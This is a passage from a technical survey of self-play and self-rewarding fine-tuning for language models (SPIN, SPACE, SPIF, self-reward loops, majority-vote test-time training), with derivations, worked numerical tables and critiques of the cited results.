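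$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-1/\beta}\, p(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

If every response starts with nonzero probability, the policy stays unchanged only when $p/\pi_t$ is the same for all responses. Both distributions sum to one, so they must then be equal. The argument assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the distributions involved.

The formula also shows how the policy approaches the demonstrations. Up to a constant, each round multiplies $\log(\pi_t/p)$ by $1 - 1/\beta$. Suppose that 60% of demonstrations for a prompt give response 1, the rest give response 2, and the model starts at 50%. Exact updates then give response 1 these shares:

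| $\beta$ | Multiplier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 54.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 69.2% | 50% | 69.2% |
| 0.1 | −9 | 98.3% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The policy converges for any $\beta$ above one half and overshoots further and further for any $\beta$ below it. A stronger penalty removes this oscillation, which is not caused by intransitive preferences. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for most of their training without oscillation. Each of their rounds lasted two epochs at a low learning rate, so training presumably stopped far short of the exact optimum.

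Because $p$ never changes, the demonstrations give the loop a fixed target and limit what the model can learn. If the model writes a better answer than the demonstration, the loss still counts it as the losing answer and makes it less probable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a changing target distribution as a way past it. Supervised fine-tuning has the same ideal endpoint, so any advantage of SPIN must come from how it uses limited data. SPIN uses the model's own mistakes as well as the answers it should have given.

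### The original results

Chen and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. They sampled 50,000 prompts from that set and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's synthetic responses, so the opponent was a mixture of the last two models. The scores are percentages, and the average covers six benchmarks.

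| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |

One more epoch of supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score to 57.23, while DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4 raised it to 61.31. SPIN passed the DPO score in its second round. Training longer on the first round's responses did not match the second round's score, so fresh responses from the newer model mattered.

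UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations human-annotated. The experiment therefore shows a small model learning from another model's stored answers and gives little evidence about learning from people. Chen and colleagues also take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was nearing its limit, but they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round on and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 in the fourth. Both changes would shrink the gains anyway.

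In one of their examples, the question is how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compares with its neighbours. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data. After three rounds, the model has learned to open with almost the same disclaimer, but it then quotes exact growth forecasts that it attributes to a 2019 report.

### Instability and the SPACE loss

Later experiments found that SPIN's performance can decline after a few rounds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, attribute the decline to SPIN's loss function, which depends only on the gap between the scores of the human demonstration and the previous model's response. If the two are identical, the gap is zero whatever the new model does, so the new model learns nothing from the pair.

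That is correct for identical responses, but Wang and colleagues extend it to the case where the two distributions match, and there it needs a correction. They write SPIN's loss as $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(y)) - \ell(f(y'))]$, which does become constant. The original loss applies $\ell$ to the difference. When $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, they are equally likely to appear in either order, and

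$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(u) + \ell(-u)\big] \ge \ell(0),$$

with equality only at $u = 0$. The expected loss therefore still has a single minimum, at the matching policy. But it is very flat. Near the minimum it rises by $\beta^2/4$ times the variance of $\log(\pi/\pi_t)$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it is a hundred times flatter than with $\beta = 1$. Meanwhile, every pair of different responses still pushes one up and the other down, and these pushes cancel only on average. Weak correction combined with noisy updates could explain the instability without a constant loss.

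SPACE replaces the comparison with a classification of each response on its own. It borrows from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to separate its samples from artificial noise. With $r(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y))$ and equal numbers of demonstrations and synthetic responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big].$$

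The first term rewards the model for making demonstrations more probable, and the second for making its old responses less probable. If the demonstration and the old response are identical, the terms cancel, so $r = 0$ and the model does not change.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a demonstration by 5 and that of the synthetic response by 25. With $\beta = 0.1$, SPIN's loss is 0.13, the same as if the demonstration had risen by 5 and the synthetic response had fallen by 15. SPACE's loss is about 5 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. Wang and colleagues found that SPIN's first round resembled the first case, with the gap between demonstrations and synthetic responses widening while the demonstrations became less probable. Under SPACE, the demonstrations became more probable.

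Wang and colleagues prove that SPACE's loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstration distribution, and that a model that reaches this point stays there. The update formula shows that SPIN with $\beta = 1$ has both properties under the same ideal conditions, so the argument for SPACE depends on how it performs when trained on finite data. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds of each method on 50,000 UltraChat prompts, starting from Mistral-7B and from the fine-tuned version that Chen and colleagues had used, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks.

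| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Fine-tuned version, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Fine-tuned version, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

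SPIN peaked in the third round on both models, while SPACE kept improving. On the fine-tuned version, SPACE led by only 0.2 points at SPIN's peak, and most of its final lead of 1.7 points came from SPIN's decline. Running SPIN with $\beta = 1$ would help separate the effect of the new loss from that of a stronger penalty. Generating three or seven synthetic responses per demonstration helped SPACE in the first round but made no difference by the third.

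Wang and colleagues also cite two remedies that keep the gap-based loss. One samples the synthetic responses from a geometric mixture of past models, much as Nash-MD mixes its opponent with the reference policy. The other filters the synthetic responses before training.

### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues place SPIN in an older family of methods. Adversarial imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert when nobody has specified a reward. In its simplest form, it is a zero-sum game between a reward function $r$ and a policy $\pi$:

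$$\max_r \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \psi(r).$$

The reward player looks for a function that scores demonstrations above the policy's responses, and the policy tries to close the gap in scores. The term $\psi(r)$ restrains the reward. If it only limits rewards to between $-R$ and $R$, the largest gap the reward player can achieve is $2R$ times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. This gap is zero only when the policy matches the demonstrations.

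SPIN uses the same network for the policy and the reward, which is $\beta\log(\pi_{k+1}/\pi_k)$ in round $k$. Given a reward $r_k$, the policy update is $\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k e^{r_k/\beta}$, which is multiplicative weights with a learned reward in place of the win rate.

Li and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds the duality gap of this game is at most of order

$$\frac{(D+B)\,R^2}{\sqrt{K}},$$

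where $D$ and $B$ bound how far the policy and the reward may have to travel. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The theorem covers only the average policy and average reward over all rounds, not the last model. It also assumes bounded rewards, a model class that contains the expert's policy, and a reward player that moves in small steps. And it applies to the linear game above, while the standard form of SPIN passes the gap through a logistic function.

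For logistic SPIN they have a separate result about the latest policy. If each round reaches its exact optimum and $\beta \ge 1$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{k+1}) \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

With $\beta = 5$, the distance falls by at least a fifth per round. The original experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which is outside this range, and the exact updates diverge at that value. Neither theorem therefore explains why SPIN worked in practice.

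### A variant with bounded rewards

SPIN's scores have no upper limit. A typical dataset has one demonstration per prompt, and some demonstrations are no better than the model's own response. A flexible network can still lower the loss by widening the gap on such pairs. Li and colleagues therefore penalise large rewards, with $\psi(r) = \frac{c}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[r^2] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^2]\big)$. Maximising the game's payoff separately for each response then gives

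$$r^*(y) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p(y) - \pi(y)}{p(y) + \pi(y)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Their method, SPIF, turns this into a regression. It trains the score of each demonstration toward $1/c$ and that of each synthetic response toward $-1/c$, and adds a penalty of strength $\zeta$ on the squared log-ratio between the new and old models.

They ran three rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples with five random seeds. The first three columns show the average of their four main benchmarks, computed from their reported scores.

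| | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 | 84.9 | 33.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 36.9 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 | 86.3 | 39.1 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 | 87.2 | 39.5 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 88.6 | 40.4 |

SPIF scored highest throughout, though its lead over supervised fine-tuning on the main benchmarks shrank to 0.7 points for the largest model. SPIN beat supervised fine-tuning only in mathematics. It did no better on the main benchmarks, a much weaker result than in the original paper.

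Training was also steadier. The size of SPIN's gradients fell from about $10^4$ to $10^{-4}$, while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100. It is less clear that the bound on rewards explains these improvements. With the settings Li and colleagues used, $\beta = \zeta = 0.001$ and $c = 2$, the regression target alone would require a demonstration's log-probability to rise by 500, but the added penalty stops the rise at about 1. When they removed that penalty, the average for Qwen3-4B fell from 66.7 to 66.0. SPIF's rewards were also much smaller than SPIN's, as the theory predicts, but a reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, and SPIF's $\beta$ was a hundredth of the value Chen and colleagues used in most rounds.

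### Whether the runs reached the ceiling

Over six rounds with Qwen3-4B, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third. Li and colleagues interpret this as the limit of learning by imitation. They extend the argument to SPPO and INPO, which use a judge's preferences instead of demonstrations, and conclude that existing self-play methods can't improve a model indefinitely.

The ceiling follows from the mathematics, but a plateau in benchmark scores doesn't show that a run has reached it. At the fixed point, the model's new responses would be indistinguishable from fresh demonstrations. In the SPACE runs, the gap between the two kinds of response kept growing within each of the first three rounds, which suggests that the model could still tell them apart, although it may have memorised the training pairs. Training a new classifier to tell them apart on held-out prompts after each round would show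 whether the model had matched its demonstrations or stopped learning early.

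## The loop in which a model rewards its own outputs

SPIN trains a model to match a fixed set of demonstrations, which limits how good the model can get. A model that grades its own responses doesn't have this limit, but its target shifts because the model doing the grading changes with every round of training.

### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues introduced this loop in January 2024 with Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written replies from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations with human rankings, and on 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contains a response, a short justification and a score out of five. An earlier fine-tuned version of the model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as the human rankings.

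In each self-reward round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training then wrote four responses to each prompt, graded every response three times and averaged the grades. The highest- and lowest-graded responses formed a preference pair unless they tied, and DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ trained the next model on these pairs. The first of the paper's three iterations was supervised training, so only the other two used self-assigned rewards, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

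| | After supervised training | After one self-reward round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, not corrected for length | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of responses | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with people on pairs of responses | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
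| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The model became a better judge without any new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because judging is itself a case of following instructions. The two self-reward rounds raised agreement with people by three points, much less than the earlier rise from 65.1% to 78.7% when judging examples were added to the supervised training. Most of the judge's measured skill therefore came from human rankings.

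The gains in response quality are harder to interpret because the average length more than doubled, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer responses tend to score higher. Human raters also preferred the later models by growing margins in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but the raters were the researchers. The models improved least at mathematics and reasoning. The loop was also not fully closed, because the researchers used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions during DPO training and determine when to stop.

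### The self-reward update as a power law

A grade that depends on a written instruction is hard to put into a formula. Theorists therefore use a simpler self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own response. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study the repeated loop with this reward, $r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y)$. If the current model is also the reference policy, the exact solution under a KL penalty becomes

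$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta \log \pi_t(y)} = \pi_t(y)^{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Each round raises every probability to the power $1+\eta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities are squared:

| Round | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
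| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

A weaker penalty speeds this up. With $\beta = 0.1$, one exact round raises the probabilities to the eleventh power, and response 1 reaches 99.6%.

The speed also depends on whether the judge and the reference policy change between rounds. In all four cases, the policy after $t$ rounds is the starting policy raised to some power. The last column gives response 1's share after three rounds with $\beta = 1$.

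| Judge | Reference policy | Power after $t$ rounds | Power at $t = 3$ | Response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | $1+\eta$ | 2 | 66% |
| Starting model | Latest model | $1+\eta t$ | 4 | 87% |
| Latest model | Starting model | $1+\eta+\dots+\eta^t$ | 4 | 87% |
| Latest model | Latest model | $(1+\eta)^t$ | 8 | 98% |

A frozen judge with a moving reference adds the same amount to the log-odds between two responses in every round. An updating judge multiplies the log-odds by $1+\eta$ each round. After ten rounds with $\beta = 1$, the initial odds are raised to the power 11 with the frozen judge and 1,024 with the updating one. Freezing the judge therefore delays lock-in but doesn't prevent it, and the model settles on the same response in both cases.

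A fixed reference prevents full lock-in if the penalty is strong enough. When the judge updates and $\beta > 1$, the power levels off at $\beta/(\beta-1)$. For $\beta = 2$, that limit is 2, so response 1 never gets beyond 66%. For $\beta \le 1$, the power grows without limit.

### A common-interest game

The loop can be written as a game between a policy $\pi$ and a judge that holds its own probabilities $q$ over the responses. Both players receive the same payoff,

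$$u(\pi, q) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log q(y).$$

For a given policy, the judge does best by copying it, because any other $q$ lowers the payoff by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$. For a given judge, the policy does best by always giving the judge's most probable response. In each round of the self-reward loop, the policy moves toward that response, with the KL penalty limiting the step, and the judge then copies the new policy.

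The game is in equilibrium whenever both players always choose the same single response, and the payoff is then zero, the highest possible. An even mixture of $k$ responses is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of $-\log k$, but it is unstable. If one of two responses starts at 50.1% and the other at 49.9%, squaring and renormalizing the probabilities ten times raises the first to 98%.

The payoff rewards agreement rather than correctness, as it does for the two copies that earn a point for matching answers. The starting policy determines the outcome, since raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. The policy also doesn't cycle as it does in the preference game, because the players have nothing to compete over and the average self-reward rises each round. A rising self-reward is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

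The outcome of training with majority-vote rewards can similarly depend on how varied the model's answers are at the start. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that, under some settings in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, runs that began with varied answers kept their variety, while runs that began collapsed stayed that way.

The power law describes an extreme case in which the judge's rewards depend only on the policy's own probabilities. A model instructed to grade may give a high grade to a good response that it seldom writes, and its grades can then change which response is most probable. The two rewards can also affect length differently. A log-probability reward tends to favour short responses, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, whereas training with the prompted judge of Yuan and colleagues produced much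 longer responses.

### When sharpening helps

A model can't gain information about the world by training on its own evaluations, yet such training sometimes raises accuracy. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) explains this as sharpening, which means shifting probability toward the responses that the model itself scores highest. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. Sharpening makes highly probable responses easier to produce, which can raise accuracy if those responses are also good.

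Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact condition for when this works. Let $\pi_a$ be the starting policy $\pi$ raised to the power $a$ and rescaled. As $a$ grows, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under $\pi_a$, between the true reward and $\log \pi$. If every response is simply right or wrong, this formula simplifies to

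$$\frac{dA}{da} = A(1-A)\,\big(m_{\text{right}} - m_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $A$ is the accuracy and each $m$ is the average of $\log\pi$ over responses of that kind. Accuracy rises as long as right responses are, on this average, more probable than wrong ones.

This condition can hold at first and fail later. Suppose the right response has probability 35%, one wrong response 40%, and 25 other wrong responses 1% each. The powers 2, 4 and 8 correspond to three rounds with an updating judge and $\beta = 1$.

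| Power | Right response | Leading wrong response | All other wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 43% | 56% | 1% |
| 4 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | almost 0% |

The first round makes the right response more common, because removing the rare errors helps it more than the growth of the most common error hurts it. After that, only the right response and the most common error remain, and the error displaces the right response. An experimenter who ran a single round would see only the initial improvement and report that self-reward works.

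Wording matters too, because the reward applies to whole texts rather than to the answers they contain. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 60%, spread evenly over six phrasings, and a wrong answer has 40%, spread evenly over two. Each wrong phrasing is then twice as probable as each right one. Squaring the probabilities lowers accuracy to 43%, and squaring them again lowers it to 16%. A vote over final answers would avoid this error.

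Huang and colleagues tested sharpening without training by drawing 50 responses and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and in some cases accuracy fell as they drew more samples. They found that these failures occurred because some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, were too weak for their probabilities to be informative, or because the most probable responses were too short to include useful reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Choosing the response with the highest log-probability divided by length generally gave larger improvements.

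They also trained models on the selected responses. Compared with greedy decoding from the starting model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose in relative terms by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 9%, with an uncertainty of more than 5 points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably somewhat too high.

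Tomihari and Sato's results bear more directly on the power law. They sampled approximately from the fourth power of the policy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics. This fourth power is the exact result of one self-reward round with $\beta = 1/3$. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on such samples for 500 training problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Sampling at the lower temperature raises each token's probability to the fourth power.

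| | Ordinary sampling | Lower temperature | Fourth power of whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 64.3% | 72.2% | not reported |

Lowering the temperature could have produced most of the original model's gain without any training. In principle, though, this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose a response begins with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. Squaring each token's probability raises A's share to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses lowers it to 18%, because each response that begins with A has a probability of only 6%. Sharpening whole responses therefore favours openings with few likely continuations.

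As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied the same sampling to a model with random weights. Its self-reward rose, but its accuracy stayed at zero. They tested no model above about 7 billion parameters, and they can't rule out that the models had been trained on the benchmark problems.

### Guarantees of confidence

Sampling adds a further difficulty, because a loop can't reinforce a response that it never draws. Fu and colleagues measure this with the policy condition number,

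$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most probable response to prompt $x$. For a single prompt, this is the average number of samples needed before the top response appears. In the example that started at 50%, 30% and 20%, it falls from 2 to 1.52, 1.16 and 1.02 over three rounds. For long texts it can be enormous. If no token along the top response has a probability above 90%, then a response of 100 tokens takes at least 37,000 samples on average.

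For the starting model, this number is the same as the coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues, who proved that in the worst case the number of samples needed for sharpening must grow in proportion to it. They also showed that algorithms that deliberately explore can avoid this cost if the class of models has a suitable structure. Fu and colleagues state a related limit for a single self-reward round. In a hard case, with $n$ samples and $|\Pi|$ candidate models, the share of prompts on which the round fails is at least of order

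$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

A round fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own top response a probability of one half or less. If the probability is above one half, greedy decoding is guaranteed to find that response, because its next token has more than half of the probability at every step.

For $T$ rounds, the main theorem of Fu and colleagues bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

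$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up, and $c$ is the smallest probability that any round's model gives to its top response on any prompt. The second term contains the condition number of the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-reward overcomes a poor starting model, and offer this as the reason self-rewarding works.

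The theorem gives less support to that conclusion than it seems to. The minimum $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. This means the fading term is never larger than the constant one, and all additional rounds together can at most halve the bound. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to make the starting model's influence negligible is of order $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$, which is never above zero. A starting model with low confidence makes $c$ small, which weakens the bound however many rounds follow. The power law does show confidence rising from round to round, but only for exact updates, which don't depend on a limited number of samples.

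More importantly, the success criterion measures the model's confidence in its own top response, not whether that response is correct. A model that gives one fixed reply to every prompt meets it perfectly. In the three-response example, if response 2 is correct, the condition number improves from 2 to 1.02 while accuracy falls from 30% to under 2%.

The proof also supports this reading. It first bounds how often the new model gives too little probability to the previous model's top response, so it guarantees that the loop keeps the early top response. With this reward, the early rounds correct a lack of confidence, but they amplify the error if the starting model's top response is wrong. Fu and colleagues nevertheless call these rounds self-correction and describe them as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

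### When chosen and rejected responses become alike

Preference training needs pairs of responses that differ in quality, and a self-rewarding model produces fewer of them as it improves. In the simple case described by the power law, a model that draws four responses per prompt, as in the original experiment, has a 7% chance of drawing four identical ones at the start of the example. That chance rises to 19%, 56% and 93% over three rounds. Identical responses can't form a preference pair, so the loop gradually runs out of training data.

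With long texts, the responses are seldom identical but can still become very similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four self-reward rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected responses. The gap between the two shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them became more alike. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

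$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference policy. Wang and colleagues prove that the last factor goes to zero as the representations of the two responses converge, whatever the value of $\hat r$.

Their remedy takes the two responses from different stages of training. The current model and the starting model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model grades them all. Its own best response becomes the chosen one, and the worst from either model becomes the rejected one. A temporary model trained on these pairs then writes seven more responses, and the best of them replaces the chosen response if the current model grades it higher. Finally, the current model trains on the improved pairs. Each round requires training two models,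 so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-reward. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-reward | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Rejected responses from the starting model allowed | 6.0% | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| Full method | 6.0% | 19.1% | 29.4% | | |

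Most of the improvement comes from access to the starting model's poor responses, and the temporary model mainly reduces the number of rounds needed. Longer responses don't explain the full method's lead, which is still 27.9% to 19.9% after correction for length. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, the lead was less than one point without that correction and about three points with it.

Wang and colleagues' ordinary self-reward baseline improved more slowly in later rounds but did not collapse, although they describe the method as collapsing. Its win rate rose in all four rounds, by 5.0, 4.7, 1.4 and 2.6 points. Their proof applies when the representations of the two responses become the same, which had not happened by the end of the fourth round.

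The stall also slows the growth of errors, because the training signal is weaker when the response a model rates highest is wrong. The remedy restores that signal without checking the response, since the current model still does all the grading. Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with fixed outside judges from the AutoJ family. A 6-billion-parameter judge gave results similar to self-grading, while a 13-billion-parameter one improved both ordinary self-reward and the new method.

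## Majority vote and confidence as rewards

A majority vote over final answers counts all wordings of an answer together, unlike the log-probability reward. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the model's samples and 0 otherwise.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this in *TTRL* as test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on test questions without seeing the correct answers. At each step, they sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The method needs final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions better than essays.

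### One question in isolation

Suppose that the vote always picks the model's most common answer. That answer then has a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0. If the current policy is also the reference policy, the exact update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor in every round:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = e^{\eta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The odds grow without limit, so the leading answer's probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. With $\eta = 1$ and the top two answers starting at 40% and 35%, the shares change as follows.

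| Round | Leading answer | Runner-up | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if the leading answer is right, but falls from 35% to 4% if the right answer is the runner-up. Under the log-probability reward, a right answer in second place could become more likely at first. Majority vote rewards only the winning answer, so here the right answer becomes less likely from the start.

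A majority vote over a few samples can pick the model's second most likely answer by chance. The table gives the probability of this for the same starting point, assuming that each of the other answers is rare and ties are broken at random.

| Responses in the vote | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the runner-up wins | 41% | 37% | 32% | 18% | 3% |

These are the chances that the vote rewards the wrong answer when the right one leads, or the right answer when it is the runner-up. The leader still pulls ahead on average, because the most probable answer is also the most likely to win the vote. If $q_a$ is the chance that answer $a$ wins, the leader's log-odds against $a$ rise by an average of $\eta\,(q_{\text{leader}} - q_a)$ per round.

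### The early race

Each win makes the elected answer more likely to win the next vote, so chance matters most at the start of training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often it changes the outcome. Suppose that two answers lead all others and that $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. When each answer has its own adjustable logit and the training steps are small, the runner-up eventually takes over with probability

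$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^c(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, $\eta$ is the step size of a policy-gradient update, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes.

With only two possible answers and eight responses per vote, the noise formula gives $\bar\sigma \approx 0.49$. If the two answers start in the ratio 40 to 35, a single vote picks the runner-up 43% of the time. But training ends on the runner-up only about 3% of the time with a step size of $\eta = 0.02$, and about 20% with $\eta = 0.1$. The rate is lower with smaller steps because they average over many votes before either answer has a large lead.

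Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked in once an answer reaches 95%. They continued some runs for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 questions that had locked in ever changed its answer.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update that makes a third answer less probable also changes the logits of the two leading answers, usually by different amounts. When the steps are small, this systematic effect can outweigh the randomness of the votes, and an answer that leads at the start may predictably lose. To include this effect, Hwang and colleagues measured how strongly each answer's logit responds to updates of the others, then simulated the competition between the answers with those responses held fixed.

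They tested the simulation on three models and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Its predictions of the winning answers, fixed before training, were better than those of a logistic regression fitted to the outcomes. This held even when 64 questions shared the trained parameters. A simpler formula that ignored the effect of other answers fitted the results only if they multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. Every answer was a single token with no written reasoning before it, so the law may not apply to long mathematical solutions.

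### The ceiling and how training exceeds it

If every question behaved like the isolated one and votes reliably picked the most common answer, training would turn that answer into the model's only answer to the question. Final accuracy would then equal the initial majority accuracy, the share of questions whose most common answer is right before training. For example, suppose the model initially answers one question correctly 40% of the time and gives the most common wrong answer 35% of the time, and these figures are reversed for a second question. Average accuracy would rise from 37.5% to 50%, while majority accuracy would stay at 50%.

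Actual training can exceed this ceiling. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a majority accuracy of 66.4%, according to Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. After TTRL, its majority accuracy was 85.2%, and even single responses were right 83.4% of the time. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each benchmark and reported these accuracies for single responses before and after:

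| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

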